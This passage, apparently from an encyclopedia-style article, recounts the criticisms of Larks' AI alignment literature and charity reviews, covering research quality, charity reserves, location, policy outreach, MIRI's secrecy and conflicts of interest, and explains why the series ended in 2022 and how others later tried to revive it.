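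The general advice to fund something that seemed underfunded came second, far behind the LTFF. Larks did not publish the number of votes or say who had named whom. Some organisations refused to answer, and Larks regretted not having promised them that the results would appear only in aggregate. Larks also warned that the question favoured well-known and well-connected groups, and that organisations on better terms with Larks were probably more willing to reply.

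The LTFF may also have been the most comfortable answer, since an organisation could name it without choosing among its rivals. The survey drew on more people than Ó hÉigeartaigh's support for GCRI did, but it gave donors no reasons, whereas he signed his name and gave reasons that a donor could assess.

It also gave them little help in choosing between research groups. One reader told Larks, in rot13, that they wanted to know which group Larks would have picked if the LTFF and similar organisations had not been an option. The reader thought the answer would help larger funders and the LTFF itself, which still had to make that choice.

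## Objections to the method, and why the series ended

Staff mostly corrected specific facts, such as how long CSER had employed researchers. Other comments were about the method, meaning how Larks judged research and what Larks assumed about charities' money, location and politics.

### Judging research quickly

Alex Flint, who had helped check the first review before publication, responded to a later one in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* (Flint, 2021). Flint praised Larks for reading the papers and forming an overall sense of their quality instead of counting them, but doubted that anyone could do this quickly. Flint most wanted to see funding for technical work with "depth", meaning work that really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI, but suspected that even the papers in the review varied hugely in depth and knew no quick way to pick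 out the deep ones. Flint tried asking which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward, and found the question "fearsomely difficult" even with several years of hindsight.

Larks had much less hindsight, since some of the papers in a December review were only weeks old. Larks' own experience also supports Flint's doubt. In 2019 Larks described several occasions of meeting respected people who admired work that Larks found pointless, and several of hearing persuasive criticism of work that Larks had admired. Larks also found technical papers harder to assess than strategy papers, but believed the technical ones were much more valuable.

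Readers could not easily correct for this, because Larks mostly kept quiet about bad papers. Larks thought the field had produced a lot of poor work and that peer review did little to stop it. Larks recognised that ignoring such work leaves everyone to discover its faults alone, but largely followed the convention of ignoring it, partly from a dislike of conflict. In the comments on the 2019 review, one reader called for more criticism of misguided work, both public and private. Seth Baum of GCRI defended peer review because he had found significantly better work in journals than outside them. Journals could have given Larks a second opinion, but often too late for a review of the year's research.

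### Growth and prestige

Flint objected more strongly to Larks' theory of how the field would succeed. In this theory, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts people who care about the cause or can't resist a puzzle. Solving some of these problems earns the field prestige and attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong", arguing that adding staff to a company or code to a program usually makes important work harder, because most people can't ignore the mess growing around them. Flint expected the same in a research field. Flint accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to aim for depth and treat growth as a by-product.

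Linda Linsefors replied that the effect of growth depends on who joins. Some newcomers already care about AI safety and need skills. Others are skilled AI researchers, some of whom will come only because the subject is now fashionable. Linsefors worried that this last group might take over the field and change its focus, but thought that ignoring the committed newcomers would produce more noise than helping them. Linsefors also doubted the comparison with a company. Someone at MIRI had told Linsefors that they hardly read other people's work, so bad papers would not distract them much. Linsefors said that the pressure to publish constantly is mostly what keeps academics from deep work.

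Flint was glad to help anyone who sincerely wanted to contribute, and narrowed the objection to using prestige to attract people. One reason was that prestige also tempts people already doing useful work to chase it. Linsefors mostly agreed, but added that some sincere people might stay away until the field became respectable.

This narrower objection also applies to the reviews. If donors reward organisations for what they publish each year, the organisations have a reason to publish more, and Linsefors blamed that pressure for the lack of deep work. Larks refused to count papers, which weakened the incentive but did not remove it.

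### How much money a charity should hold

In 2018 Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted more than a year's spending in reserve, because large reserves leave money idle and mean a charity no longer needs to convince donors of its value. A commenter objected that a charity that keeps 12 months' spending in reserve and fundraises once a year comes close to bankruptcy every year.

Suppose a charity spends $100,000 a month and normally raises a year's spending each December. If it holds $1.2m just after one drive, it has nothing left when the next one begins. If it holds $1.8m, it still has $600,000, which gives it six months to recover from a bad drive. Larks, however, had been counting the money before the drive. A charity with $1.2m at that point could raise nothing for a year and still survive until the following December. The same number of months therefore means something quite different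 depending on when the charity counts its money:

| Reserve | Money left when the next drive begins | Survival time if that drive fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, counted after the drive | $0 | None |
| 18 months, counted after the drive | $600,000 | 6 months |
| 12 months, counted before the drive | $1.2m | 12 months |
| 18 months, counted before the drive | $1.8m | 18 months |

Larks explained this reasoning but conceded that the rule was rather unfair, because it amounted to a game with other December donors over who would give last. Larks agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable and used that threshold in 2019. That year MIRI had about 1.4 years of spending in reserve and GCRI about 1.2, which put both between the old threshold and the new one. Larks treated the threshold only as a guide, and still planned to give to CHAI, which had 2.2 years in reserve.

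Baum worried that even the new threshold could put off senior people with families and mortgages. Another commenter expected charities with short runways to favour work that looks impressive quickly. If so, a donor who insists on low reserves may get more papers to judge but less of the depth Flint wanted.

### What the search missed

The reviews could miss research, as happened with a sequence on infra-Bayesianism by a forum user called Diffractor. Larks explained why in *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*. Larks gave priority to posts by named organisations, and Diffractor's profile didn't list one. Larks hadn't noticed the sequence on any organisation's research page, and no organisation Larks contacted had mentioned it. None of the posts ranked high by karma on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. Several other filters also missed the sequence.

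The filters Larks described rely on either a researcher's institution or the work's popularity. A researcher with no employer in the field, writing difficult mathematics that few people vote on, could do excellent work and still fail all of them. This matters less to a donor choosing between organisations. But in 2018 Larks also planned to reward individual researchers for useful work they had already done, and a donor who wants to do that needs to hear about people like Diffractor.

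Another reader asked in 2018 why Larks had left out Distill, an online journal with well-regarded research on how neural networks work internally. Larks had no principled reason. The subject was outside Larks' field, and Larks had run out of time, especially for work done outside the organisations a donor could fund.

### The Bay Area

From 2018, Larks stated a mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Larks considered the area very expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional, and thought many funders were biased towards groups based there.

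In 2021 Owain Evans, an AI researcher whose papers Larks had reviewed, suggested looking at evidence instead of such general arguments. Donors could compare organisations that did similar work, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the Bay Area with DeepMind in London. Evans thought enough people had worked in both places to make the comparison meaningful. Evans also pointed out that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies.

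Larks doubted that such a small and messy sample could settle the question, and thought the answer would rarely matter. A donor who has read CHAI's papers learns almost nothing more about its quality from its location. Larks also believed, without having checked, that they had supported Bay Area organisations more than others. Evans agreed with most of this, but asked how much Larks expected location to affect a new organisation.

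Location could still help donors judge a new organisation, which has no papers to read, but Larks generally left new organisations to donors who knew them personally. Larks' point about biased funders is stronger. If funders neglect groups outside the Bay Area, a donation to one of them could achieve more even when the group's research is no better.

### Policy and the public

Larks' view of policy had larger consequences, because it gave donors a reason to pass over a whole kind of work. Larks argued in 2016, and again in later years, that governments consult experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so useful rules on AI would have to wait until leading AI researchers agreed they were needed. Campaigners who pushed earlier might look like ignorant opponents of technology and make those researchers harder to persuade. Larks concluded that outreach to the general public probably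 did more harm than good.

A commenter on the first review replied that this made more sense if the field was already close to a winning path. The commenter was more pessimistic, so was willing to take greater risks. They thought success would probably require much of the population to understand the danger.

In 2019, Baum questioned Larks' use of nuclear power as the one case where scientists were relatively happy with strict safety rules. Baum said many nuclear scientists and engineers were not happy with them, and suggested recombinant DNA research as a better example. Baum agreed that researchers' support was important, but pointed out that much AI policy sets standards or coordinates work without restricting anyone. Flint took Larks' side in 2021, favouring direct contact with policymakers over broad campaigns.

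Michael Dickens, a donor who published a long account of where to give in 2024, put policy ahead of technical research and was most optimistic about advocacy for government rules to pause or slow AI development. Dickens had once been even more pessimistic about policy than about technical research, but no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. In a rough model, Dickens estimated that a dollar spent on policy did about three times as much good as one spent on research. Dickens built the model after deciding, and acknowledged that research came out ahead if it had close to an even chance of succeeding without government intervention.

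Dickens and the 2016 commenter disagreed with Larks for much the same reason: the worse the prospects without public action, the more a risky campaign is worth trying. Dickens also had evidence that didn't exist in 2016. Opinion polls suggested that the public took warnings about extinction better than many advocates had predicted, and SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had won wide support before the governor vetoed it. This evidence weakens the case for avoiding the public, but it doesn't settle Larks' main concern, which was whether campaigns make AI researchers more hostile to safety.

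### Research that nobody outside could read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most results private unless it decided to release them. Larks' method depended on published research, and MIRI had published almost nothing that year. Larks found this "very awkward to deal with".

Larks saw good reasons for the policy. Some safety research might help people build dangerous AI, and researchers might avoid such work if they had to publish it. Donors who insisted on seeing results could push an organisation into releasing something harmful. If the world needed secret research, Larks didn't know of anyone clearly better than MIRI to do it.

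Donors can't fund an organisation just because it says it is doing important work in secret. It might have produced nothing, or its researchers might be fooling themselves. Larks noted in 2019 that talented, isolated teams had often spent years on pointless projects. Secrecy could also make the field look unproductive and put off new researchers.

Larks considered ways for donors to trust MIRI without reading its work. Large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it, but Larks knew of no such arrangement. Donors could also rely on the researchers' character if the researchers were exceptionally ethical and donors understood their moral code, but Larks did not think this was true of MIRI or of many other organisations.

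In both 2018 and 2019, Larks wrote in the encoded conclusion that they could not give to MIRI "in good faith" because it disclosed so little, and added that its budget was already large. Larks still praised MIRI's earlier work as groundbreaking and hard to replace, and did not conclude that its research had become worse. A donor could have treated that record as evidence about the secret work, at least for a year or two, and Scott Alexander was willing to trust MIRI in 2019. Larks also considered the example that donating would set, since donors who pay for results they can't check invite other organisations to take advantage of them.

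### Conflicts of interest

Larks began with strict standards on conflicts of interest. In 2016 Larks criticised Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI over its analysts' personal ties to the people they were assessing. By 2019 Larks had conflicts involving Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and declined to evaluate either.

This approach no longer worked in 2021, because Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest and another ethical obligation prevented disclosing all of them. Larks therefore told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review.

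The warning was honest, but donors could do little with it. Donors who know that a reviewer has ties to one charity can discount the section on that charity and trust the rest. With this warning, they had to discount everything, without knowing by how much or in which direction. They could still check the budgets and read the linked papers, so the warning mainly weakened the comparison between organisations, which depended on Larks' judgement.

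### The decision to stop

On 30 August 2022 Larks announced the end of the series in a short note, partly in case someone else wanted to take over. Larks gave lack of time and conflicts of interest as reasons (*Larks's Quick takes*, 2022). Larks had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

The remaining reason was that large donors now funded the field much better. Larks named Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm had begun making large grants that year, and argued that a small donor has three options:

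- **A large organisation that the big funders support.** Funging is almost total, so the donor can pick any of them.
- **A large organisation that the big funders have rejected.** The donor has a high chance of being wrong about it.
- **A small organisation that the big funders haven't heard of.** Larks probably couldn't help the donor with it either.

The first point depends on how the big funders set their grants, because funging is nearly total only if the large funder would have filled the gap itself. Suppose a charity needs $2m and Open Philanthropy plans to cover whatever other donors don't. If someone gives $10,000, Open Philanthropy gives $10,000 less and spends that money elsewhere. But Larks had complained in 2018 and 2019 that Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its support to 50% or 60% of a charity's need. If it gives this charity $1m and leaves the rest to others, the $10,000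 helps fill a gap that Open Philanthropy would not have covered.

Larks' point about rejected organisations is stronger. When several funders have studied a charity and turned it down, the donor who gives anyway may be the one who overestimated it most. But funders make mistakes, and in 2017 Larks did not want the field to depend on a single grant-maker's judgement. A donor who always defers to large funders can't correct their mistakes, and an independent review is one of the few ways to find those errors.

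Larks was probably right about unknown small organisations, given how easily the reviews had missed Diffractor. But the list leaves out small organisations that larger funders know, such as GCRI. It spent about $250,000 in 2019, had received $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and appeared in Larks' giving plans every year from 2016 to 2019. A comparison could still help a donor decide whether to support a group like that.

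FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after the note. Charities could no longer count on it to fill their funding gaps, so a small donor's gift was less likely to displace a large one. This strengthened the case for a review aimed at individual donors, but it did not give Larks more time or reduce the conflicts.

### Attempts to revive the reviews

The day after the note, Nuño Sempere asked whether a research assistant would help, and argued that the reviews could now have their impact by changing the views of Open Philanthropy and FTX. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions in the field, but recognised that Larks' time had also become more valuable. An assistant could have reduced the work but not the conflicts of interest, which would also have worried a large funder.

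The question came up again in July 2023, when Eevee (2023) asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why nobody did for work on the long-term future what GiveWell does for global health. Gooen answered that money had not been the main constraint, but that this was changing. Gooen also thought that people in the field were too friendly with one another to provide enough candid evaluation. Jason, a commenter, was less hopeful about the benefit to donors, guessing that at least the top fifth of organisations would find funding anyway. Jason added that reviews go out of date quickly when a field changes fast.

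Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund a new evaluator if someone could do it well, but had a more numerical method in mind. Larsen measured projects in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. For example, if a campaign has a 4% chance of passing a law, and the law would lower the risk by one percentage point, the campaign is worth:

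0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

This would supply the common unit that Larks lacked. Larsen called the figures terrible but better than nothing, and expected more work to improve them. Another commenter replied that the uncertainty was so large that a final number could mislead donors who didn't know the field well.

In the same thread, Manifund's Austin Chen offered to pay for past or new reviews. Larks did not accept the offer there, and nobody reported a payment. Larks kept posting on the EA Forum, including an essay on public fundraising in December 2023, but had published no new review there by mid-July 2024.
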